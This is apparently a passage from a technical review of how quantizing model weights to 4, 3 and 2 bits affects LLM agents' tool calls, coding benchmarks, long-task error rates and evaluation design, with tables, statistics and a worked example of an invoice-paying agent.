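An error that a model almost never makes at 16 bits will probably not become common at four. If the model often makes the error at 16 bits, the rate may double or hardly change at four, and the user has to test the 4-bit file to find out. Someone who can't run the 16-bit model could use an 8-bit file as the baseline, since none of the telecom error rates changed significantly at eight bits.

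The 4-bit Gemma files shared a scale across blocks of 32 weights and the Qwen files across blocks of 128, which complicates this conclusion. Smaller blocks normally reduce rounding error, so this difference is unlikely to explain why Gemma did worse, but nobody has quantized both families the same way to check.

### The repair prompt

If a few familiar errors account for the damage, a targeted fix might undo it. Jang and colleagues made the harness check each call against the tool schemas before running it. When a call fails the check, the model receives the error and an instruction to correct it, up to three times. Constrained decoding, which they recommend but did not test, would rule out missing tool names.

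With the repair prompt, the 4-bit Gemma-4-31B's calls to missing tools in telecom fell from 38.3% to 2.9%, and no episode used up its error budget. Its task score rose by 5.9 points to 71.3%, above the 16-bit model's 66.7% without repair. The 16-bit model gained less from the prompt, reaching 68.9%.

The drop in the error rate overstates the improvement because the benchmark doesn't count bad calls that the harness's check blocks. In one published episode, the model repeatedly produced invalid calls, but the harness caught them all and the log contains no missing-tool errors. The higher task score is better evidence that the prompt helped.

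That gain was the only significant one among 15 combinations of model and precision, so chance may have contributed to it. However, it occurred in the one combination where quantization had added many failed calls, as the explanation predicts. The 4-bit Gemma-4-26B-A4B's score fell by 4.2 points with the prompt, which is within the range of chance but gives no reason to use the prompt for every model.

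### Coding agents

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested how 4-bit weights affect coding agents, which can often discover their mistakes by running the programs they write. It used 115 easy and medium problems from OJBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, after every model had failed all the hard ones. The agents' only tool ran Python code and returned the output, and they could use it about five times per problem. Each agent attempted every problem three times, for 345 attempts in all. In the last two columns, the three numbers show how many problems the agent solved at 16 bits, with AWQ and with GPTQ, in that order.

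| Model | Accuracy, 16-bit | AWQ | GPTQ | Solved without the tool | Solved with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.8% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 17 / 0 / 3 | 10 / 25 / 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 21 / 17 / 17 | 18 / 15 / 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 13.9% | 10.7% | 11.0% | 0 / 0 / 0 | 48 / 37 / 38 |
| Devstral-Small-2507 (24B) | 4.6% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 13 / 17 / 19 | 3 / 4 / 0 |

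No model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, but the agents solved so few problems that the test could easily have missed a real loss. All three Qwen models scored lower in both 4-bit versions, and the 32B model's drop of about three points with AWQ was nearly significant.

The 7B model's accuracy barely changed, but it reached its solutions differently. At 16 bits it solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 with the tool. With AWQ it solved none without running code and 25 with the tool. Greater use of the tool explains only part of this change. The model skipped the tool or failed to call it correctly in about 115 attempts at 16 bits, and it still did so in about 90 of its 345 attempts with AWQ, but none of those 90 succeeded.

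The 4-bit model may still be able to solve these problems without the tool. In all eight attempts where the original succeeded without the tool and the AWQ version also succeeded, the AWQ version ran its code first. It may have become more inclined to test easy solutions, as its instructions told it to do. Rerunning the problems without the tool would show whether it can still solve them.

Devstral changed in the opposite direction. It tried to use the tool in 42% of attempts at 16 bits, 27% with AWQ and 21% with GPTQ. But even at 16 bits, 77% of its calls did not follow the required format, so it may have learned a different notation from the one the harness accepts.

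All four models are old by late-2026 standards. The Qwen2.5-Coder family dates from 2024 and this version of Devstral from July 2025. Newer models such as Qwen3.6-27B make far fewer basic errors with tools, so the size of these shifts may not carry over to them. The study still shows that nearly equal accuracy can hide a much greater dependence on feedback.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Suppose a small firm has a local agent that pays its invoices. The agent can look up suppliers, ask the owner a question and send payments, which the bank won't reverse.

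Calls to missing tools move no money, but if the 4-bit agent made as many of them as Gemma-4-31B did, it would waste time, and a strict error limit might stop it before it finished. The dangerous errors are those the harness can't detect, such as a payment to the wrong supplier or one the owner hasn't approved, and the error budget for those is zero.

The error rates from τ²-bench don't cover this kind of mistake. In retail, a call counts as failed if the order number doesn't exist, but not if it belongs to a different order. The task score should catch the mistake because the benchmark checks the final state of the database, so the two Qwen3.6 models' steady retail scores are somewhat reassuring. For the Gemma models, the data can't exclude a loss of more than 7.5 points.

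*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied three large models on the retail and airline tasks of the benchmark's predecessor and compared each run with a correct solution. Each extra or missing action that changed data reduced the odds of success by 55% to 96%, compared with 1% to 19% for actions that only read data. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which fails any run that makes an unwanted change to the database, but a mistaken payment that can't be reversed is also a failure in real use.

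If the margin account is right, the payments most at risk are those where the original model was close to choosing wrongly. If that model sometimes pays without asking the owner, the 4-bit version may do so more often. The owner can check for this by running the agent on past invoices with a fake payment tool. One run isn't enough, because it can miss a rare error that could still happen with real money.

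With AWQ, the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B agent succeeded only when it could run its program and look at the output. This suggests another problem for the invoice agent, which can't make a trial payment. It can check the supplier's name and the amount beforehand, but the result of the payment comes too late to be useful.

Retrying after an error is also riskier than in the telecom test. The repair prompt doesn't risk repeating an action, because the harness rejects the call before running it. But a payment can go through even if its confirmation is lost, and a second attempt then pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost confirmations with two small Llama models at four bits. When the harness simply retried, it duplicated an action in 53% of trials. On the payment tasks, attaching a unique key to each request let the server recognise repeats and eliminated the duplicates.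 Without a 16-bit comparison, the 53% doesn't measure the effect of quantization, but it is relevant to the kind of agent that people run locally.

As a precaution, a more precise version of the model could decide on each payment while the 4-bit one handles the rest. *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents* tested a similar arrangement on τ²-bench with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and found no general benefit from the extra precision. At the first point where the 4-bit and 16-bit models would have acted differently, the 16-bit model supplied one action and the 4-bit model then continued. This changed the outcome in 16% to 21% of runs, but it spoiled about as many tasks as it rescued. Replacing the action with one from a second 4-bit version of the same model changed about as many outcomes. The experiment did not single out irreversible actions, so the precaution might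 still work for payments.

Requiring the owner to approve every payment is a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's precision. In the tasks that Cuadron and colleagues studied, 14% to 18% of steps changed data, so requiring approval for those steps would interrupt the user about once every six steps. Their safeguard combined such approvals with reminders of the rules and a shortened history, and it raised the success rates of the models they tested. A simulated user gave the approvals in those tests, and a busy owner may check requests less carefully.

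## At how many bits agents stop working

Jang and colleagues found that agents complete about as many tasks at four bits per weight as at 16, so a user who is short of memory has reason to try three bits or two. In a study published in September 2026, Prejzner ran three models at six levels of compression to find where agents fail and whether that point differs between models. The performance of all three collapsed between three bits and two.

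### Three Polish models at six precisions

Prejzner's benchmark has 67 tasks in a simulated weather service. The agent has five tools, one each for getting the current weather, getting a forecast, sending an alert, converting temperatures and listing nearby cities. The tools always return the same result for the same call, and a program checks the agent's calls and answers. Fifteen tasks are easy, and most of the other 52 need a chain of two to six calls.

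In one task, the user asks in Polish for the weather in Katowice and a list of cities within eighty kilometres. The agent must then fetch a four-day forecast for the first city on the list and give the average temperature for days two and four in Fahrenheit. The list starts with Kraków, the farthest of the four cities, so a model that takes "first" to mean "nearest" fetches the wrong forecast.

The three models are Bielik-11B, its smaller descendant Bielik-Minitron-7B, and Llama-PLLuM-8B, a Polish adaptation of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of the 67 tasks each one solved.

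| File type | Bielik-11B | Bielik-Minitron-7B | Llama-PLLuM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 80.6% | 44.8% | 19.4% |
| Q6_K | 83.6% | 46.3% | 17.9% |
| Q5_K_M | 74.6% | 52.2% | 10.4% |
| Q4_K_M | 53.7% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| Q3_K_M | 71.6% | 46.3% | 22.4% |
| Q2_K | 4.5% | 14.9% | 1.5% |

In the last step, from 3 bits to 2, Bielik-11B went from 48 solved tasks to 3, the 7B model from 31 to 10, and PLLuM from 15 to 1. Chance is an unlikely explanation even for PLLuM, whose 3-bit version solved 14 tasks that the 2-bit version failed, while the 2-bit version solved none that the 3-bit version failed. If the two versions were equally good, each of those 14 tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and the probability of all 14 favoring the same version would be 2 × 0.5¹⁴ = 0.00012. Ten pairs of tasks share a prompt, which inflates the counts somewhat, but the drop remains significant in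 all three models without them.

PLLuM solved 6 of 15 easy tasks at eight bits, so its score had little room to fall. Prejzner had planned to test it further only if it solved half. Prejzner made the 7B model's 3-bit and 2-bit files from its 8-bit file, and llama.cpp warns that quantizing a file twice can severely reduce quality. This could exaggerate the 7B model's drop, but that model kept more of its ability at two bits than the other two did, so double quantization can't explain why all three dropped.

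Bielik-11B also did badly at four bits, the most popular setting. It failed 19 tasks it had solved at eight bits and solved only one it had failed, but it did better again at three bits. The dip relative to the two neighbouring settings in the table is no longer significant once Prejzner removes the paired tasks and corrects for multiple comparisons, and he has no explanation for it. All six Bielik-11B files came from one uploader, so testing someone else's Q4_K_M file would be an easy way to check whether this one is defective.

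### How general the threshold is

The file type names make the threshold look lower than it is. Based on Llama-3.1-8B's measured file sizes, the collapse happens somewhere between about 4.0 and 3.2 actual bits per weight, and Prejzner tested no files between those two values.

Other models show a similar collapse. Schwartz tested Qwen3.5-2B at several levels of precision on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The BF16 version solved 28 and the Q3_K_M version solved 30, but none of the three 2-bit versions solved more than two. In Hu's study of tool failures, the Q2_K version of Llama-3.1-8B completed fewer than eight tasks even when all the tools worked.

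All these models have 11 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may tolerate lower precision. The quantization method also matters, since SignRound V2 avoided the 2-bit collapse on the short tests by Jiang and colleagues. Prejzner calls the threshold a property of k-quantization, which the evidence supports better than a general rule about two bits. The threshold doesn't extend to the KV cache. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), refusals of harmful requests broke down with a 6-bit cache in one model and only with a 2-bit cache in others.

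### Different failures at the same threshold

Although Prejzner's models collapsed at the same point, they failed in different ways. In 37 of its 64 failures at two bits, Bielik-11B gave a final answer in the first step without calling a tool. In 36 of those, it reported a temperature, a forecast or a sent alert that no tool had produced. Fifteen of the answers repeated 7.5°C from an example sentence in the instructions. A harness that counts failed tool calls would record none in these 37 runs.

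The 7B model ran longer before failing. At two bits, its median failure took four steps and about 9,100 tokens, compared with one step and 1,500 tokens for the 11B model. At three bits, 27 of the 7B model's 36 failures used every step the task allowed.

At every precision, PLLuM's main problem was that it chose the wrong calls or gave the wrong values, even though most of its output followed the required format. Hu's 2-bit Llama, which descends from the same model as PLLuM, also produced well-formed calls in 102 of 120 runs, but it usually repeated one call until it ran out of steps.

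2-bit files of the same model can fail in different ways. Two of Schwartz's three files hit the time limit on 300 and 371 of the 500 problems, which he attributes to endless loops. The third timed out on only 29 but solved only two problems, so a monitor that looks for loops would miss most of its failures.

Some of the failures at high precision were easy to fix. At eight bits, the 7B model often wrote its first two calls correctly and then put the next tool's name in the wrong field. When the harness gave it one chance to repair a malformed step, it solved 38 tasks instead of 30. The extra chance made no difference to the 8-bit 11B model, which didn't make that mistake.

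### An answer key that moved the threshold

Prejzner's first full run put the collapse one step higher, between four bits and three (p = 0.0215), because of a problem with the answer key. Some correct averages had decimals such as 7.76, and the checking program required those exact digits. An agent that used the right method but rounded an intermediate result to one decimal place therefore failed. This accounted for 14 of 96 failures on arithmetic tasks.

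He then replaced the numbers with ones for which rounding makes no difference. In the Katowice task, the two forecasts are now 7.0°C and 8.0°C, so the average is 7.5°C, or exactly 45.5°F. After this change, the loss from four bits to three was no longer significant. Presumably the 3-bit models had rounded intermediate results more often, so the flaw had penalised them more.

Two other scoring problems emerged later. On a separate set of ten tasks, the 8-bit Bielik-11B often found the right number but omitted the quotation marks that the answer format required. Accepting answers without the quotation marks raises its score from 2 to 9 and the 4-bit version's from 0 to 4, so the gap between them grows from two tasks to five. In some other tasks, the checking program failed any agent that used a tool, although the prompt did not forbid it. Prejzner kept the original scores and published corrected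 ones or a rerun beside them.

### Recovery from tool failures

Hu's study of temporary tool failures, published in October 2026, uses twenty tasks. Each requires looking up an order, its customer and a discount, and half also require looking up a shipping fee. Hu first ran every task without faults. If the agent succeeded, Hu reran the task once for each call on the path to the answer, making that call fail once. To recover, the agent only had to repeat the failed call.

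Hu wrote five versions of the instructions. The table shows the 8-bit model's recovery rate minus the 4-bit model's, in percentage points, on tasks that both had completed without faults.

| Instructions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a worked example | +20.2 | +8.3 |
| Prose, first version | +3.9 | −3.3 |
| Prose, second version | +4.4 | −10.0 |
| Numbered rules | +4.2 | −50.0 |
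| Short commands | 0 | +35.0 |

Only the differences of +20.2, −50.0 and +35.0 are statistically distinguishable from zero. Someone who tested Qwen with only the numbered rules would have concluded that quantizing to four bits makes an agent much more robust.

The prompt can also determine whether there seems to be a threshold. With the first prose version, Llama's recovery rate fell from 89% at four bits to zero at three. In 31 of the 32 failures, the 3-bit agent reported the temporary fault as permanent. With the second prose version, the recovery rate was 73% at four bits and 76% at three. Only the original instructions told the agent to retry several times before giving up, but the versions also differ in other ways, so Hu doesn't attribute the result to any one sentence.

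For Llama with the short commands, whether the 8-bit or the 4-bit version scores higher also depends on which tasks are included and how strictly the harness scores the answers. Strict scoring rejects unevaluated expressions and anything outside the required JSON. The table again shows the 8-bit score minus the 4-bit score.

| Tasks counted | Tolerant scoring | Strict scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Those each version completed without faults | −17.5 | −42.9 |
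| Those both versions completed without faults | 0 | −33.3 |
| All twenty | +28.3 | −15.0 |

Under tolerant scoring, the 8-bit version completed 19 of the 20 tasks when there were no faults, and it recovered from faults on those tasks 82.5% of the time. The 4-bit version completed only ten tasks but always recovered. This comparison favours the 4-bit version because its recovery rate excludes the harder tasks, which it couldn't complete even without faults. Both versions always recovered on the nine tasks that both could complete. If the tasks a version couldn't complete without faults count as failures, the 8-bit version scores about 78% (0.95 × 82.5%) and the 4-bit version 50%.

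Strict scoring reverses this because the 8-bit version submitted an expression instead of a number in 30 of its 38 successful recoveries, compared with 3 of 20 for the 4-bit version. The 8-bit file is the better choice here if the user's harness evaluates such expressions, and the 4-bit file is better if the harness rejects them.

### The model that did better at five bits

In May 2026, Schwartz published a result that seems to contradict the usual expectation that quantization makes a model worse. His tool auto-bench ran 22 files of Qwen3.5-2B on one easy SWE-bench problem, with eight attempts per file. Q5_K_M solved it every time, while BF16 never did. The original weights, running in vLLM, succeeded once. Schwartz concluded that the base model was broken for this task and that "quantization somehow fixes it", but cautioned that he had tested only one problem and one model family.

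Eight attempts per file are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the most extreme pair, BF16 and Q5_K_M. If the two were equally likely to succeed, the eight successes could fall among the sixteen attempts in 12,870 equally likely ways. Only two of those give all eight to one file, so the p-value is 2 / 12,870, or 0.00016. The 22 files and the vLLM run form 253 possible pairs, and multiplying the p-value by 253 to correct for choosing the most extreme one still gives 0.04.

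Most of the other differences are much less certain. These p-values come from the same calculation (Fisher's exact test), without any correction:

| Comparison | Successes out of 8 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 and Q5_K_M | 0 and 8 | 0.0002 |
| BF16 and Q3_K_S | 0 and 5 | 0.026 |
| BF16 and Q8_0 | 0 and 4 | 0.077 |
| Q8_0 and Q5_K_M | 4 and 8 | 0.077 |
| BF16 and original weights in vLLM | 0 and 1 | 1.0 |

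Eight attempts also say little about a file's actual success rate. After eight failures, the rate could still be as high as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 1 − 0.025^(1/8) = 0.37. After eight successes, it could be as low as 63%. And if one file really solved the problem 30% of the time and another 60%, a test with eight attempts each would find a significant difference only about 13% of the time. For an 80% chance of finding it, the number of attempts per file would have to be roughly

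n ≈ 8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With 30% and 60%, this gives 40.

More attempts at the same problem would not show whether the result applies to others. In June, Schwartz ran the same files once on each of the 500 problems:

| Version | One problem, eight attempts | 500 problems, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights in vLLM | 1 | 26 |
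| BF16 | 0 | 28 |
| Q8_0 | 4 | 37 |
| Q6_K | 7 | 58 |
| Q5_K_M | 8 | 62 |
| Q4_K_M | 1 | 27 |
| Q3_K_S | 5 | 20 |

On the full set, Q5_K_M still solved more than twice as many problems as BF16. This pair had already stood out in Schwartz's first experiment, so the new comparison needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and its p-value is about 0.0002. Q3_K_S had beaten BF16 five to zero on the single problem but solved fewer problems than BF16 on the full set.

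The advantage of Q5_K_M is probably real in this setup, but "repair" is too strong a word, since the file still failed on seven of every eight problems. The number of bits doesn't explain the advantage, because Q4_K_M solved 27 problems while another 4-bit file, Unsloth's UD-Q4_K_XL, solved 57.

The running times suggest a more modest explanation. In the first experiment, the eight BF16 attempts took under four minutes in total, while the attempts with Unsloth's UD-Q5_K_XL file took 18 minutes and all succeeded. BF16 normally generates text more slowly, so its agent was probably stopping early. If this model is almost equally likely to make another tool call or finish, small rounding changes from quantization could keep the agent working. An instruction to continue might then have the same effect. The logs could confirm or refute this.

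The sampling settings are another possible factor. Schwartz used the ones Qwen recommends, which include a strong penalty on tokens that have already appeared, although code has to repeat names constantly. He notes that he hasn't tested their influence separately. Such settings can matter more than quantization usually does. In Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the same 500 problems at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token.)

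Random sampling can make a good model score very low in a single run. When Prejzner reran Bielik-11B at a temperature of 0.7 with three random seeds, the 8-bit version solved 8, 49 and 48 of the 67 tasks, and the 3-bit version solved 13, 43 and 51. Someone who had run only the first seed at 8 bits and only the last at 3 bits would have seen the score rise from 8 to 51 with heavier compression.

The larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B doesn't repeat the pattern, since its original weights did better under vLLM than either quantized file in the same test. Schwartz suspects that running many agents in parallel caused some of the timeouts, so the test's ranking is provisional.

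### Designing a sound comparison

The quantized and unquantized versions of a model should attempt the same tasks, and each task should count only once in the statistical test, however many times the agents attempt it. Repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so they are not independent evidence. In a study by Mehboob and colleagues, a 32B coding model lost three points with AWQ. The p-value for that loss was 0.027 when all 345 attempts counted separately, but 0.051 when each of the 115 problems counted as one unit. Correcting the 0.027 for the study's eight comparisons raised it to 0.21.

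Small differences need many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 problems, and the scores of a single unchanged agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ the difference to detect, each version needs about

runs ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, typical of the agents in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs of each version, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. The paper reports the same figures from its own analysis. One BF16 run of Schwartz's 2B model took nine hours, so nine runs of each of two versions would take his machine about a week, and a 27B model would take far longer. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't avoid the problem, because scores still varied between runs.

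A collapse takes far fewer tasks to detect than a small decline, so an individual user can test for one in an afternoon. If the 8-bit version of a model solves six tasks and the 2-bit version fails all six, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared BF16 with 4-bit versions of Qwen3.5 in three sizes. The 4-bit version scored higher at some sizes and lower at others. For the 4B model, the difference was not statistically significant, but the results exclude a loss of more than 1.3 points from quantization and allow a gain of up to 17.3. That range is more useful than the lack of significance to someone deciding whether to use the 4-bit file, though it leaves the actual effect almost unknown.

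A general claim about quantization also has to hold across several prompts. A user who will run only one harness can test with its instructions, as Hu recommends, but the result may not hold if those instructions are rewritten.

Published results should state the scoring rule, including what the harness repairs and whether it accepts a rounded number or an unevaluated expression. Testers should also keep the complete logs. Hu calculated the strict scores from saved runs without running either model again, and Prejzner's stored runs showed which correct answers the checking program had rejected.

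## Long tasks under quantization

Most tasks in Prejzner's benchmark need between two and six tool calls. A coding agent that adds a feature to a large program may need 150. An error rate too low to show up in the short tasks could still keep the coding agent from finishing, so short tests can't show how many bits the agent needs.

### How errors add up

A long task takes dozens to hundreds of calls, and later calls build on earlier ones. An agent can't fix a bug before it has found the right file, and a test result is useless if the agent edited the wrong one. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 much longer tasks, on which agents used an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt, nearly 50 times as many as in the Claude Code run that Raschka logged.

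Suppose each call goes wrong with probability e, the agent repairs a share r of its errors, and one unrepaired error ruins the task. With n calls, the chance of success is

success = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

If each call is 99% reliable, an agent completes 22% of its 150-call tasks when it repairs none of its errors and 47% when it repairs half of them. The table also covers shorter tasks and a slightly higher error rate, such as quantization might cause.

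| Errors per call | 10 calls | 50 calls | 150 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, none repaired | 90% | 61% | 22% |
| 1%, half repaired | 95% | 78% | 47% |
| 1.5%, half repaired | 93% | 69% | 32% |

If the agent repairs half of its errors, the rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.5% per call lowers the success rate by about 2 percentage points on a 10-call task and 15 points on a 150-call task. That repair rate is plausible, since Gemma-4-31B recovered from 55% of its failures in the telecom test by Jang and colleagues.

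The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly across tasks, which makes it too pessimistic. If the rate of unrepaired errors per call is 0.5% on half the tasks and 1.5% on the other half, the average is still 1%, but the agent completes 29% of its 150-call tasks instead of 22%.

A test by Unsloth suggests that this effect can be very large. Unsloth had BF16 and quantized versions of Qwen3.8-27B continue 300 texts, and checked how often each quantized version still matched BF16 after 32 tokens. The most heavily compressed versions choose the same next token as BF16 about 77% of the time. If the disagreements were independent, these versions would match BF16 for 32 tokens in a row only 0.77³², or 0.02%, of the time. Unsloth reports about 8%. The 77% and 8% figures may come from different texts, but that is unlikely to explain why the reported rate is several hundred times the calculated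 one. Some passages, such as code copied from a file, are probably so predictable that even a heavily compressed model matches BF16 on every token.

Errors can also lead to further errors, which the formula ignores, so it is too optimistic. *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, by Umans, a company that hosts models for programmers, makes this argument about a 4-bit version of a 744-billion-parameter model. The 4-bit version scored within a point of the 8-bit version on five short benchmarks. Umans then let volunteers use it on their own projects for four days. They loved the speed at first, but several complained of mistakes, and one went back to the 8-bit version after about three hours.

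Umans attributes the complaints to small errors accumulating over long sessions. However, one volunteer saw the model's reasoning break down early in a session, which accumulation doesn't explain. Umans also told the volunteers in advance that it doubted the model's quality, so their reports weren't blind.

*Towards Efficient Agents* (2025) tested a research agent with 8-bit weights and activations. Each pass through the model was faster, but the agent retried 3.5 times as often and took longer overall. On a slow laptop with a time limit, the time spent repairing errors can make the agent fail the task.

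The formula also leaves out the agent's ability to solve the problem. An agent can make 150 valid calls and still write the wrong program because it misunderstood the problem. The effect of quantization on long tasks therefore needs to be measured.

### DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench

Datacurve's *DeepSWE* benchmark (unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview) has 113 programming tasks from open-source projects in five languages. Datacurve reports that the reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 in the older SWE-bench Pro. An agent averages about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes per task. Epoch AI notes that Datacurve wrote new tasks and that the solutions were never added to the public projects, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

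The agent can't see the tests used to grade its work. When it finishes, the grading program applies its changes to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests there. The tests check how the project behaves, so any working solution is accepted. A task counts as solved only if every new and existing test passes.

Under this rule, small defects can fail a whole task, so a slight decline in code quality can turn many solved tasks into failures. When Kim ran Qwen3.8-27B in BF16, it solved only 44 tasks, or 39%, but passed 83% of the new tests on average. On the tasks it failed, it must still have passed about 72% of those tasks' new tests on average.

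*Terminal-Bench* (2026) has 89 tasks drawn from real command-line work, each with its own environment, tests and human-written solution. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of them. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* explains that some relied on outside software that had since changed, some set limits too tight for a valid solution to finish, and some had instructions that didn't match the tests. The repairs raised the score of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, by 12.1%, according to the release note from Terminal-Bench (2026). Faulty tasks can therefore change a score more than a moderate loss of precision does.

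### Results by bits per weight

Unsloth ran both benchmarks on Qwen3.8-27B and twelve compressed versions of it: Unsloth's own (marked UD), ISTA-DASLab's GSQ-RCO versions, and two in the EXL3 format. Kim collected the results and read the DeepSWE figures off a chart, to within about half a task. The DeepSWE figures aren't whole numbers because Unsloth averaged at least three attempts per task. The Terminal-Bench scores cover 82 of the 89 tasks.

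| File | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved (of 113) | Terminal-Bench score | DeepSWE, share of BF16 | Terminal-Bench, share of BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 45.7 | 59.2 | 100% | 100% |
| UD-IQ4_XS | 4.16 | 41.0 | 55.7 | 90% | 94% |
| UD-Q3_K_XL | 3.80 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 93% | 96% |
| EXL3 "3.00" | 3.77 | 35.3 | 55.3 | 77% | 93% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_S | 3.50 | 40.4 | 54.9 | 88% | 93% |
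| UD-IQ3_S | 3.47 | 39.0 | 59.8 | 85% | 101% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | 3.00 | 29.0 | 51.2 | 63% | 87% |
| EXL3 "2.20" | 2.91 | 11.0 | 43.1 | 24% | 73% |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 2.85 | 33.0 | 53.0 | 72% | 90% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ2_S | 2.75 | 28.0 | 42.7 | 61% | 72% |
| UD-IQ2_S | 2.50 | 24.5 | 44.6 | 54% | 75% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ2_XS | 2.50 | 19.0 | 37.8 | 42% | 64% |
| UD-IQ2_XS | 2.27 | 14.5 | 41.0 | 32% | 69% |

Files near four bits solve about 90% as many DeepSWE tasks as BF16, while those at three bits and below solve at most 72% as many. The decline is steep but less severe than in Prejzner's smaller models, which failed almost completely at Q2_K. Even the smallest file in the table solves 14 or 15 tasks.

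All twelve files keep a larger share of their Terminal-Bench score than of their DeepSWE score. The compounding formula predicts this if DeepSWE's tasks need more calls. But the gap could also arise because DeepSWE is harder for this model, since the same loss of ability usually removes a larger share of successes from a harder test.

Very few extra unrepaired errors would be enough to account for the whole loss on DeepSWE. If a task takes 150 calls, one more unrepaired error per 1,400 calls would reduce the number of solved tasks by a tenth. The 3-bit GSQ-RCO file keeps 63% of solved tasks, a loss that would require one more per 325 calls. A test with a few dozen short tasks is unlikely to detect either increase in errors.

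That 3-bit file scores 96.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, almost as high as BF16's 97.7%. The model may also write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning for a single AIME problem, so length alone doesn't explain the contrast. One difference is that on AIME the model can revise its reasoning before it submits an answer, while an agent's bad edit stays in the project until the agent notices it.

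Another explanation is that the BF16 model solves nearly every AIME problem, many of them probably easily, so AIME detects moderate damage poorly. But easy tests can't be the whole explanation. Qwen reports only 79.5% for the original model on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, yet Migdał's *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* found no loss there even with a 2-bit file.

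Unsloth warns against using 1-bit files of Qwen3.8-27B for tool calls, because they call tools endlessly or not at all. Larger models may tolerate much more compression. Unsloth reports 65.8% on DeepSWE for a 1-bit file of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, more than the 42.2% that Qwen reports for the unquantized 27B model. An earlier model in that DeepSeek series has 284 billion parameters, over ten times as many as the Qwen model.

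### Why reports on four bits disagree

Other tests find little or no loss at four bits. NVIDIA's 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B comes within 1.6 points of BF16 on Terminal-Bench, and imec's *Lost in optimization* found that it solves at least as many DeepSWE tasks as the original, according to Kim. NVIDIA also reports that the much larger Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B scores 76.0 on Terminal-Bench in BF16 and 76.4 at four bits. Migdał, who spent about $3,000 on rented graphics cards, found that a 17 GB Q4_K_M file matched BF16 on Terminal-Bench. A 2-bit file did noticeably worse, and on the tasks it solved, it took as many turns as BF16 but wrote about a quarter more tokens.

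Part of the disagreement comes from the units. Unsloth's 4.16-bit file solved 4.7 fewer DeepSWE tasks than BF16, which is a tenth of the tasks BF16 solved but only 4 percentage points on the 113-task benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, the same file was 3.5 points behind, not far from NVIDIA's 1.6-point gap.

The files also differ in size. Q4_K_M averages about 4.9 bits per weight for this model, nearly a fifth more than Unsloth's 4.16. NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits, and more if the quantizer leaves parts of the network at higher precision. Someone who reads that "4-bit" files are safe and downloads the smallest one gets a different file from the one that produced the good results.

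Chance could explain much of what remains. If every DeepSWE task had a 40% chance of success, the difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard error of about 4 tasks. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the error somewhat smaller, but a gap of 4.7 is still weak evidence. The 3.80-bit file even scored higher than the 4.16-bit one. Still, all five files between 3.4 and 4.2 bits solved fewer DeepSWE tasks than BF16. That looks like a real loss, but they share a single baseline, so a lucky BF16 result would make all five look worse.

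Small tests can make a quantized model look better or worse than it is. Desigeek (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B 34 short Python exercises. The BF16 version solved 9 on the first attempt, a 4-bit AWQ version solved 14, and an 8-bit version solved 15. Desigeek concluded that the 8-bit format was the stronger one. In a later comparison of cache formats, the same 8-bit version solved only 10, apparently with the same settings.

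The evidence so far is consistent with a 4-bit model losing anywhere from none to a tenth of the long tasks, and the larger 4-bit files are the safer choice. Narrowing this range would take a lot of agent time. By the rule given earlier for comparing two versions, detecting a 4-point difference on DeepSWE could take about 20 runs of each version, and a single run takes 94 hours at 50 minutes per task.

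At this precision, the calibration text doesn't seem to matter much for agents either. RadixArk (2026) calibrated its 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B on news articles, in samples of 512 tokens. With Claude Code, the quantized model solved 62 of 84 Terminal-Bench tasks, or 73.8%. RadixArk didn't run BF16 for comparison, but Qwen reports 73.0 for the original model with a different harness.

### How NariQ works

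NariQ, which Kim released in November 2026, is an attempt to keep this ability at three bits and below. Like QTIP, it rotates the weight matrices and stores them with trellis codes. Its main changes concern which errors the quantizer penalizes most.

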